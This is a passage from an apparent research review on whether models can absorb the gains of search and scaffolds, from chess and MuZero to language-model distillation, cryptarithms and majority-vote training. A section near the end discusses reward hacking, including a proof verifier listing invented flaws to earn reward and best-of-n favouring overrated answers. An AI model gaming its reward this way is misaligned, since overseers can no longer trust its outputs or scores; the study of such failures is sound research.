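Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's one-evaluation player and 566 to Leela's. These players would be expected to score only about 2% and 4% against the same networks with search. Both are still far better than an untrained network, and Leela's player, which uses a single evaluation, nearly equals the student of Stockfish.

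The exact gaps are uncertain. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) quotes earlier figures from the same study, in which AlphaZero's two searchless players were rated 1620 and 1853, about 150 points lower, while the student's rating was still 2299. That difference is too small to account for the effect of search, but it is larger than many of the differences between searchless players.

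### Later networks, and what search adds to them

The strongest searchless players have since improved. Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer on games that Leela had played against itself with search. It reached 2347 with a single evaluation, using about a thirtieth as much computation per move as the 270-million-weight student. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 191 million weights that reached 2374 with one evaluation and 2466 with one per legal move.

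The second figure is almost exactly AlphaZero's rating with 400 simulations. The two ratings come from different tournaments, but both tournaments used the 2299-rated student as a reference point. A network without tree search can therefore now play about as well as AlphaZero did with that much search.

General progress accounts for part of this. The new network has about seven times as many weights as AlphaZero's, and its design suits chess better. In a comparison of small models trained on the same data, a better way of representing relations between squares added 83 points by itself.

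Monroe and colleagues also put their network into the full Leela engine, replacing an older one of about the same size. The new network was 278 points stronger than the old one without search, and it made the engine over 100 points stronger with search. Leela then won three online engine tournaments in which Stockfish also competed. The new network narrowed the gap between playing with and without search, although frequent draws between top engines also compress rating differences. Search remained useful, and as in expert iteration, the better network made it stronger.

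### Where the remaining gap comes from

Part of the problem might be that imitating a search is the wrong way to learn to play without one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two mismatches. The student learns how often the search examined each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. It also learns from positions that arise when both sides search, but a weaker player without search will reach different ones.

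They tried to correct both mismatches in the 2374-rated network by having it play itself without search and reinforcing moves that improved its chances. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 17 ± 8 Elo points. This is probably an overestimate, since that version was the best of many. Longer training might do more, but so far correcting the mismatches has recovered only a small part of what search adds.

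In their tests, the original network found 99.9% of forced checkmates in one move, but only 77.2% of those in four and 58.0% of those in five. Longer puzzles need more correct moves, which explains some of the decline. But the right first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time, compared with 99% for a mate in two. One would expect this decline if the number of layers limits how far ahead the network can calculate.

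But some failures have a different cause. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move each layer of a Leela network favoured. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output was a different and usually safer move. The network was therefore deep enough to calculate these solutions.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target was not at fault either. Positions like these are probably so rare in training games that the network learned a general preference for safety. Weakening that preference by changing the network's internal activations as it ran recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. A longer search also recovered them. On an ordinary set of puzzles, the same intervention raised accuracy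 from 88.6% to about 92%, so it removes only part of the gap.

Puzzles are also an imperfect measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. A developer who measured absorption only with puzzles would have missed the decline.

The network's size also matters. Braun trained a student with only 470,000 weights, less than a thirteenth as many as the main network, on positions from the main network's training. With 100,000 search steps per move, the student reached 2873, still slightly below the main network with 1,000 steps.

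### Search during training and search at test time

These chess results compare finished players, so they don't show how much search contributed to training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of search during training and testing in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the results of its actions instead of receiving the rules. They trained versions of it on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small 9×9 board. They used a scale on which an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero, which searches during both training and testing, scores 100%.

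Search can help training by providing better targets for the network to imitate and by choosing better actions, so that the network learns from more useful situations. A version that looked only one step ahead when computing its targets, and acted without search, had a median score of 46.7%. Using a deeper search only for the targets raised the score to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both gave 90.3%, although this version used no search in the test.

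The median hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Score without search at test time, after full search in training |
|---|---|
| Hero (video game) | 100.3% |
| Minipacman (simplified Pac-Man) | 96.8% |
| Cheetah (simulated running) | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pacman (video game) | 92.5% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% |
| Humanoid (simulated standing) | 87.7% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% |
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 32.6% |

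In Go, the network won 40% of its games against a strong amateur-level program when it played without search and 72% when it used search. One would expect search to matter in Go, which has long chains of moves and replies. But it also mattered in Acrobot, a control task with rare rewards, while in Sokoban, a puzzle known for demanding planning, removing search lowered the score by only about a tenth. It is therefore hard to predict from a task's description how much of the gain from search a network will absorb.

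Search at test time has limits. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents use up to 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman. Replacing MuZero's learned predictions with an exact simulator usually raised scores by only about two percentage points, even though errors in those predictions build up as MuZero looks further ahead.

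The network's evaluation of positions was another weak point. A simple search that tried every action in turn, without using the network's move probabilities, did much worse than no search, even with the exact simulator. It reached many unlikely positions where the network's estimates were unreliable, then chose actions based on those estimates. A search helps only if it stays mostly within positions that the network can evaluate reliably.

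### How much training replaces how much search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training it takes to replace search in the game Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies at many stages of training. On the 9×9 board, these copies then played while searching between 1 and 512 positions per move.

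For a given playing strength, ten times more training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. At that rate, a hundred times more training compute would reduce it by a factor of about 225. The trade-off held until the search had shrunk to a single position, at which point the network was playing without search.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much the network will play, since training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose the original training used as much compute as searching a million moves. Increasing training tenfold then takes as much extra compute as searching nine million moves. It cuts the search compute per move by fourteen-fifteenths, so it saves compute overall after about 9.6 million moves.

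Jones had expected play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that compute in one could so easily replace compute in the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might meet. This explains why a single search takes much less compute than a training run, but it doesn't predict the particular rate of ten to fifteen.

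The rate also comes from comparing many networks, including larger ones, so it doesn't show how much search training can replace in any one network. 9×9 Hex is also small enough for perfect play. Jones's best players matched a program that never makes a mistake, so more search couldn't help them. Braun's chess network, by contrast, was still gaining from search at 100,000 steps.

### What may not carry over to language models

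Board games make search unusually easy. The rules determine exactly what each move does, so a program can simulate millions of continuations without error. They also determine who has won, so even a poor network can be trained on the correct result of each game. Some language-model tasks have automatic checks too, such as running tests on code. But nobody has a perfect simulator of how a customer will respond to an email, and no rule determines which of two research plans is better.

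A chess position also has only about thirty legal moves, and the network gives a probability for each, so the student can learn how the search rates every move. A language model chooses from a large vocabulary at each step, and its full answers may run to thousands of tokens, so a search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Miłosz and colleagues note that training that compares full probability distributions takes little compute in chess but a lot over a language model's vocabulary.

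Another difference is that the chess networks had to choose a move after a fixed amount of computation, whereas a language model can do more sequential computation by writing a chain of thought. A gap that persists in a single evaluation may therefore shrink when the model reasons this way.

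## Experiments that train language models to imitate search and long reasoning

Because a language model can write before it answers, developers can train it either to give a scaffold's final answer immediately or to write out the steps that led to that answer. Only the first option was available for the chess networks.

### Scaffolds distilled into direct answers

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, to answer questions without writing out intermediate steps. They first ran the model inside a scaffold on questions without known answers, usually several times per question, and kept the answers on which the runs agreed. They then fine-tuned the same model on only the questions and those answers.

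Yu and colleagues used four simple scaffolds. In the first, the model rewrites a question in more detail before answering it. In the second, it removes irrelevant or leading remarks from the prompt, such as the user's own guess. In the third, which is for judging two chatbot replies, the model lists criteria, scores the replies on each criterion separately and combines the scores. The fourth, used for mathematics, is ordinary chain of thought.

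| Task | Original bare | Original scaffolded | Trained bare | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 469% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 93% |
| Trivia with a leading remark | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 122% |
| Judging chatbot replies (agreement with people) | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 154% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | −1% |

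As a judge, the trained model wrote four tokens per decision, compared with about 2,100 for the scaffold. The 469% on joining letters mostly reflects practice. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own majority answers, without the scaffold, its score still rose from 30% to 69.5%. The same training did not improve its score on coin flips, so the gain there came from the scaffold.

The exception was mathematics, where training on 7,461 questions and answers did not improve the model's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wrong answers in the training data are probably not the main reason. About 57% of the answers were right, and on the letters task the model scored 87.5% even without the agreement filter, although the scaffold for that task was right less than half the time.

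A better explanation is that the other scaffolds mostly changed how the model understood its task. On coin flips, the bare model's accuracy rose from 56% to 67% when the prompt explained that "flip" means "reverse" and asked for a yes or no. Training can easily store a clarification like that in the weights. But a word problem needs a series of calculations that each use the previous result, and the series differs from problem to problem. A single pass through the network can do only a limited number of these calculations in sequence.

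### Shortening the reasoning

Later experiments removed the reasoning gradually. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with full worked solutions and deleted a few more tokens from the front at each stage of training, until only the answer remained. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. A model with 7 billion weights solved just over half of the GSM8K problems without writing any steps. Yu and colleagues note that the method still falls short of written reasoning.

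Another approach keeps the intermediate steps but doesn't write them out in words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues fed the network's internal vector back in as its next input, instead of first turning it into a token. With GPT-2, this latent reasoning solved 34% of GSM8K problems, compared with 17% for direct answers and 43% for written reasoning. The network still does extra sequential computation for each answer, even though the reasoning no longer appears as text.

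Training a model to give shorter answers can lose more ability than the drop in accuracy suggests. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports that training a student only on a teacher's final answers made its responses 27 times shorter and lowered its accuracy by 4.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions. But the student trained on the best mixture of short and long answers scored only 38.9%, and guessing scores 25% because each question has four options. The loss is therefore a large part of the student's advantage over guessing.

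*Masked Self-Distillation* shows how much the result depends on the task. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B solved 86% of problems in about 260 tokens with its reasoning mode off and 94% in about 2,300 tokens with it on. After it was trained to act as if it had already seen all the reasoning, it solved 92% with an eighth of the reasoning mode's tokens. The absorbed share of the accuracy gain was therefore about 75%, although answers of nearly 300 tokens have room for a short worked solution.

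The collapse in accuracy happened on graph colouring, not on school mathematics. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, which usually takes some trial and error. After ordinary fine-tuning on final answers, the model wrote only about 70 tokens and correctly coloured 88.7% of familiar kinds of graph, compared with 92% when it used full reasoning. But on graphs that needed six colours instead of three or four, its accuracy was only 11.4%. Models trained to skip 70% of the reasoning and write the rest got 79.5% of these harder graphs right, well above the original model's 45% with full reasoning. Testing only on familiar graphs would have given an absorbed share of 95% for the direct answers.

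Accuracy can also mislead when a model has a reasoning mode that users can switch off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B models trained to match a copy of themselves with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the original model wrote about 3,700 tokens per competition problem. The trained models had moved the reasoning into the answer, writing between about 15,700 and 18,600 tokens, close to the 17,600 that the original wrote with reasoning on.

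By 2026, frontier models could do much of this mathematics without any reasoning text. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests from September in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately. The model solved 97% of a newer set of grade-school problems and 77% of a set of competition problems. It also solved 78% of chess puzzles, but did worse on puzzles that people solve by elimination, with 31% of sudoku questions and 15% of questions on KenKen, a related puzzle with arithmetic. These results show that the failure of Yu and colleagues on school mathematics was not a permanent limit, though they don't show whether distillation, size or a change of design made the improvement possible.

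### A search that models failed to copy

If a direct answer leaves too little room for a search, researchers can write the search out and train the model on that text. Patel (2026) tried this in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, using a public competition with nine kinds of puzzle, each generated by a fixed program. Entrants could train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for NVIDIA's 30-billion-weight Nemotron-3-Nano. The model had 7,680 tokens for each puzzle.

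Patel wrote a solver for each kind of puzzle, ran it on newly generated examples to produce written explanations of its steps, and fine-tuned the model on these explanations. This worked almost perfectly for Roman numerals, unit conversions, falling objects and substitution ciphers. It failed on cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for digits. Patel's solver solved 71% of them, and most of the rest were ambiguous. The trained model solved only between 1% and 7%, no matter how Patel wrote the explanations.

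Here is a simplified cryptarithm. Each letter is a different digit, and ★ means plus, minus or times.

- AB ★ AB = CCB
- BA ★ BB = BDA
- BD ★ AC = ?

A search might go like this:

1. Minus can't be right, because the first equation would give zero. Plus would double AB, and doubling changes every last digit except 0, so B would be 0. The result would be below 200 and have the form CC0, which leaves only 110. Half of 110 is 55, which doesn't end in 0, so plus is wrong too.
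2. With times, two squares fit the pattern CCB: 15 × 15 = 225 and 21 × 21 = 441.
3. Try 15, so that A = 1, B = 5 and C = 2. The second equation becomes 51 × 55 = 2,805. That has four digits, and BDA has three. Drop this candidate.
4. Go back and try 21, so that A = 2, B = 1 and C = 4. The second equation becomes 12 × 11 = 132, which fits if D = 3. Keep it.
5. The last line is 13 × 24 = 312, so the answer is DBA.

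The competition's puzzles are much harder. Each sign stands for a different one of about two dozen operations, and in some puzzles all the numbers are written backwards. That allows up to 50 billion combinations of digits and operations. Symbols are assigned to digits at random, so a solver can't guess a digit from its symbol.

### Verdict-as-token

Steps 3 and 4 each end in a verdict, "drop" or "keep", which has to follow from the numbers on the same line. Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the trained model's attempts and found that the attempts went wrong at these verdicts. On the most common kind of elimination line, the arithmetic was always right, but the verdict was right only 35% of the time. In one attempt, the model was looking for a product ending in 4. It worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, but then wrote that nothing matched and dropped the correct operation.

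Patel calls this "verdict-as-token". The model has learned that such a line usually ends in "drop", but not the comparison that should decide it. Training hides the problem because the model always predicts the next word of a correct narration, in which every earlier verdict is right. When the model writes on its own, one wrong verdict can discard the solution, and the model then searches among the wrong candidates. Half of the attempts contained a false line by about the 552nd token. The model's error in predicting the narrations, the usual measure of training progress, fell almost to zero, so it did not reveal the problem.

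Most of Nemotron's layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which is an unusual design, so Patel first suspected that the model couldn't keep track of the search. Training three other models on the same narrations ruled this out as the main cause. Qwen3.5-4B solved 4% of the puzzles, and Llama-3.2-3B and gpt-oss-20b solved 1% each, compared with 3% to 5% for Nemotron.

A more direct test was to reveal which digit each symbol stood for. After training on puzzles with the full key, Nemotron solved 57% of a set of 42, compared with 5% with half the key and 3% with no key. The increase with the full key is far too large to be chance, although 42 puzzles give only a rough estimate and revealing the key makes a puzzle easier in several ways. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, find the operations and write the answer once it no longer had to search for the digits.

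Patel also tried reinforcement learning and training the model on its own correct solutions. Neither raised its performance on cryptarithms above the same low level, because the model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

### What worked instead

Self-training did help with another kind of puzzle, bit manipulation. The model sees seven to ten examples in which one string of eight zeros and ones is turned into another, and must find the rule and apply it to a new string. The rule combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of the string. Patel trained the model on its own correct solutions. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 65.6% after one round and 67.8% after two, and the share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. Earlier training had already raised accuracy from 8% to 52.6%, so self-training supplied the smaller part of the total gain.

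Several hand-written narrations of the same task gave only about 5%. Patel attributes this to their author already knowing the rule and stating it without showing how to find it. Nothing the model had written before that point would let it work out the rule. The model's own solutions can't depend on an author's knowledge in this way.

Familiar wording may also explain some of the advantage of self-training. Some of the narrations began with words that the model doesn't normally use to start an answer. The model could predict these narrations with 92% to 95% accuracy when given the beginning, but on its own it always started in its usual way and never began the trained procedure.

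The competition's winners got around the cryptarithm problem by computing in advance which operations and digits could produce each pattern of repeated symbols, such as AB, AB, CCB in the example above. They then trained the model to memorise the lists for 4,205 patterns. In the simplified puzzle, the model would recall 15 × 15 and 21 × 21 instead of finding them. After recalling the candidates, the model starts with the equation that has the fewest and checks each candidate against the other equations. The winners used a similar catalogue of 5,238 rules for bit manipulation. They scored 92% overall, while Patel's 85% was the median of 4,355 teams.

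The winning model still searches in the text it writes. It tries a candidate, checks it, and goes back for the next if the check fails. The catalogue made this search short enough for the model to write out reliably. Patel's conclusion that memorisation and checking can be distilled but search cannot is therefore too strong.

### How far the cryptarithm result reaches

Patel's study is unusually detailed, but it is one person's work on one set of artificial puzzles, with a single training run for each result. The adapters were small, at about 3% of the model's weights in the main setup. Patel compared the 3% to 5% range with much larger models only by giving those models the puzzles without training them. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, solved one of twenty. Nemotron-Super, with 120 billion, ran out of tokens on all twenty, so its score of zero may reflect the 7,680-token limit more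 than its ability to search.

The amount of training matters even more. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess student on about 530 million positions, whereas each cryptarithm round with narrations used about 700 to 3,700 puzzles, which the model saw two to eight times. With so few puzzles, a model can fit the training text by memorising parts of it and learning common phrases, and the result would look just like verdict-as-token.

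The training method can also matter. *H²SD* (2026) studies self-training on sudoku with a teacher that has seen one of the student's own correct solutions. Asking the teacher to rephrase the solution raised accuracy by 27.5 percentage points under one training rule and lowered it by about five points under another. A dozen failed attempts with related methods are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

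Patel also argues that cryptarithms have no honest left-to-right reasoning to imitate, because the solver has to backtrack. But text can record backtracking, as the five steps above do, and the model can look back at what has been tried. However, a full search can be very long, and the model has to use that record correctly every time. When Patel trained models on complete searches, about two-thirds of their attempts looped until they ran out of tokens.

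### Models that did learn to search in text

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Stream of Search*. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple search programs recorded everything they tried while playing, including the dead ends, and a small transformer was trained on 500,000 of these records. It solved about half of a set of new problems, while a model trained only on the shortest correct solutions solved about a quarter. After further training on its own results, the model trained on search records solved 36% of the problems it had previously failed to solve, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

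In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) first trained a transformer to write out the full searches of A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, on mazes and Sokoban puzzles. They then trained it repeatedly on its own shorter searches that still found the best solution. The final model solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had first learned to imitate.

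These models show that search can be learned as text in at least some cases, but they had large advantages over Patel's. They were trained from scratch on one kind of problem, with far more examples, and the rules were always the same. In a cryptarithm, by contrast, the model has to discover what the signs mean while it searches for the digits.

General-purpose models have often learned long reasoning by imitation, but small ones do so less reliably. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 7 billion weights that learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The smaller model solved 55.5% of a set of hard competition problems, while GPT-4 solved 9.3%. Yet the paper also reports that models trained this way sometimes copy only the form of reasoning, repeating "wait" and "alternatively" without reaching an answer.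 *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion weights don't consistently benefit from imitating long reasoning.

Yin and colleagues responded by using a tree search to build their training text. One model proposed steps, such as splitting the task or stating a hypothesis, and a different model reviewed them so that the two would not miss the same errors. If the final answer was wrong, the search returned to an earlier step. Training a student model on the successful paths improved results on mathematics and planning compared with standard distillation, but the scaffold still did much of the searching before training began.

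DeepSeek tried to make tree search part of its training but gave up, and its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the attempt among those that failed. The company had a model divide its answers into steps and searched over possible steps, using a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer was. It then trained both models on the results. This is expert iteration, but text has far more possible continuations than a chess position. When DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each step, the search got stuck on poor solutions. The second model was also hard to train, and its bad estimates misdirected the search. DeepSeek concluded that the search could improve answers at run time, but that repeated improvement through search and training remained difficult.

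DeepSeek's search failed for a different reason than Patel's experiment. Patel had a good solver but a student model that couldn't copy it, whereas DeepSeek couldn't build a search that kept producing better training data. DeepSeek succeeded with reinforcement learning on checked answers, during which the model began to recheck its work and change its approach in its own text.

### The condition that best separates success from failure

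Imitation tends to work when the model can infer each next piece of text from the text before it. For a direct answer, the model has only the question to work from. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, Llama 2 learned to answer directly for coin flips but not for school mathematics. A written search gives the model more to work from, but only if it includes the evidence for every decision. The Countdown and Sokoban records included this evidence, but the hand-written bit-manipulation narrations did not. Models also differ in what they can infer from the same text, which is why GPT-6 Astra can answer school mathematics problems that Llama 2 could not.

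Cryptarithms show that this isn't enough. All of Patel's models could surely compare two digits, and some of the narrations put the evidence right next to the verdict, but the verdicts were still wrong. The training data also has to be varied enough that the model can predict the next word only by actually making the comparison, and the whole search has to fit within the token limit. If that is right, Patel's narrations should work better with hundreds of thousands of puzzles and a much longer limit. The study did not include that experiment.

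## Experiments that train on sampled, voted and checked answers

A model can also learn from its own answers if a scoring model, a vote or an answer key separates the good ones from the bad. Patel's model solved too few cryptarithms to learn from its successes, but many models solve ordinary mathematics and programming problems often enough for this kind of training to work.

### Best-of-n distilled into one answer

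Best-of-n takes n times as much compute as a single answer. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models to give an answer as good as best-of-n's on the first try. They checked answers with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

The simplest approach is to run best-of-n many times and fine-tune the model on the winners. But a large n makes each training example expensive, and progress stops once the model matches its target. The practical version of BOND needs only three answers per prompt. It repeats best-of-2 in many small cycles, which together have the effect of a large n. One step goes like this:

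1. The current model writes one answer. An older, slowly updated copy of it, called the anchor, writes two.
2. The reward model picks the better of the anchor's answers, and training makes the current model more likely to write it.
3. If the current model's own answer scores below both of the anchor's, it gets a penalty of ln 16. Otherwise it gets none.
4. The anchor's weights move slightly towards those of the current model, and the next step begins.

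Best-of-n favours answers according to the logarithm of their rank, which is the fraction of the anchor's answers that score no higher. The penalty of −ln 16 for losing to both of the anchor's answers is chosen to match this logarithm for an answer in the middle. Such an answer has a log rank of ln ½, and it loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is also ln ½. Because the logarithm drops steeply near zero, this training does more to remove bad answers than to find exceptional ones.

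In a summarisation experiment, models trained to match best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 sampling levelled off, sooner for smaller n. The version with a moving anchor kept improving. Google also used the method to train its open Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues mainly measured the reward model's scores and the distance from the original model, so their results don't show what share of the best-of-n gain the model absorbed.

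Mathematics does allow the calculation, because a program can compare each final answer with a key. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on about 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight answers per problem and went through the whole set twenty times. The scaffold to compare it with is best-of-8 with a perfect checker:

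| Test | Original, one try | Original, best of 8 | Trained, one try | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 55% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 28.5 | 55.2 | 39.6 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 (a hard American school contest) | 7.4 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 25% |

In theory, repeated cycles can push the share above 100% if the model is tested on the tasks it practised, but these tests used new problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give scores for both kinds in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. After their longest training run, the model had absorbed 57% of the gain from best-of-256 on the problems it had practised, but only 31% on new problems from the same collection.

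### Majority vote as the reward

Without an answer key, the model's most common answer can take its place. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this procedure:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and a program extracts the final result from each.
2. The most common result becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The model trains on 32 of the 64.
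4. The updated model votes again on the next pass, so the labels can change.

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 without giving it the answers. Its average score on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The original model's vote was right on about 37% of them, so training absorbed about 113% of the gain from voting. The trained model's lead over that vote amounts to only about one question. But on AMC, an easier contest, a model with 1.5 billion weights finished more than 20 points above its original vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute such results to repeating the vote during training, since the labels improve as the model does.

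The model trained on the test questions, so these scores don't show how well it would do on new ones. However, training on one test also raised scores on others. On MATH-500, training on answers chosen by vote worked nearly as well as training on the true answers.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 33% of those at the second-hardest level. Its failures on the easiest problems therefore probably had causes other than difficulty, such as running out of tokens or giving answers in a form that the program couldn't read. Training cut its answers to these problems from about 2,300 tokens to 600 and raised its accuracy on them to 71%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22% to 39%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly attributes most of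 the gain from a short training run to formatting. With a scoring rule that ignored the format, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which is better evidence of improved reasoning.

### Training a model to correct itself

In a verification loop without outside feedback, asking the model to find its own mistakes can make its answers worse. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to try again. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

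Fine-tuning the model on pairs of wrong and right solutions raised its second-attempt accuracy to 54.2%, less than two points above its first attempt. The model learned to fix the errors in the training data, which the original model had made, but not the new errors it made itself. It also learned to leave most answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved the first problem, since the model practised on its current mistakes. But the model still learned not to change its answers, because giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns as much reward as correcting a worse one.

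Kumar and colleagues avoided this by training in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises any change in how the model makes its first, so the model can increase its reward only by improving the second attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the second score minus the first. This bonus raises the reward when the model corrects a wrong answer, lowers it by the same amount when the model spoils a right one, and adds nothing when the model repeats its answer.

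After this training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second, and the second attempt turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 1.4% of cases. On HumanEval, a programming test, another Gemini model's second-attempt score rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, but its first-attempt score slipped from 53.7% to 52.4%, so it had learned to use the loop without getting better at answering on the first attempt.

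The absorbed share is not meaningful for the mathematics result because the original scaffold lowered the score. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues trained a model only on single attempts. Its first answers were slightly better, at 61.8%, but asking it for a correction lowered its score to 59.4%. A developer therefore has to decide before training whether the model will run inside a correction loop.

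Trained correction also works well with voting. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting among 32 separate attempts added 7.4 points, while making 16 attempts, correcting each once and then voting added 10.5.

### Training a model to check its own proofs

An answer key can't check a proof, and a model can reach a correct final number by faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a DeepSeek model to judge proofs as well as write them. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs 0, ½ or 1, and a verifier model then learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score.

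A verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the flaws it listed didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and made its verdict part of the reward. The second model's average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

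They then used the verifier to train the proof writer. When asked to judge its own proof, the writer tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In the new training, the writer had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment 24%. A worthless proof could therefore still receive a reward of 0.24 if the writer accurately listed its flaws, but it received nothing if the writer declared it perfect.

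The finished model could both write and assess proofs, but its best results still came from a scaffold. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight assessments and wrote a revision for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own assessments.

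Here training made the scaffold more useful, because it gave the search a better critic. Shao and colleagues don't report scores on the same competitions without the search, so we don't know how much of the search's gain the model absorbed.

### When the checker is wrong

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the checker. The invented flaws in DeepSeek's verifier training are an example. Best-of-n has a similar problem, because it favours answers the reward model overrates, and does so more strongly as n grows. Sessa and colleagues warn that if n gets too large, the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

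A vote is a weaker checker than an answer key because it contains no outside information. Suppose that 11 of 64 answers to a hard question share the same wrong result, five are right, and the other 48 are scattered among different wrong results. The most common wrong result becomes the label, so the 11 answers that match it are rewarded and the five right answers are not. The other 48 correctly get no reward, so 75% of the 64 rewards are still correct.

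Zuo and colleagues use this effect to explain why training still worked on AIME, where only 37% of the labels were right at first but 92% of the rewards were correct. But rewards can be mostly correct and still reinforce a wrong answer. In the example, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, so the next vote will probably favour that answer even more. Their explanation shows how training can discard scattered mistakes, but not how it could find the right answer to such a question. To improve there, the model would have to learn something useful from other questions.

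Later studies describe the same failure. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round unless a tool checks it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward is reliable only while the right answer has the majority, and proposes monitoring each question for signs of collapse. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to solve some AMC problems that it had originally got wrong by majority vote, but lost the ability to solve some that it had got right. The average score can therefore rise while the model becomes consistently wrong on part of the test.

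### The pass@k dispute

Even with a perfect checker, reinforcement learning may only make a model succeed more often on problems it can already solve. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem and measuring the share they solved at least once (pass@k). They reasoned that if the original model can solve a problem in 256 tries, training it to succeed in one try hasn't added the ability to solve it.

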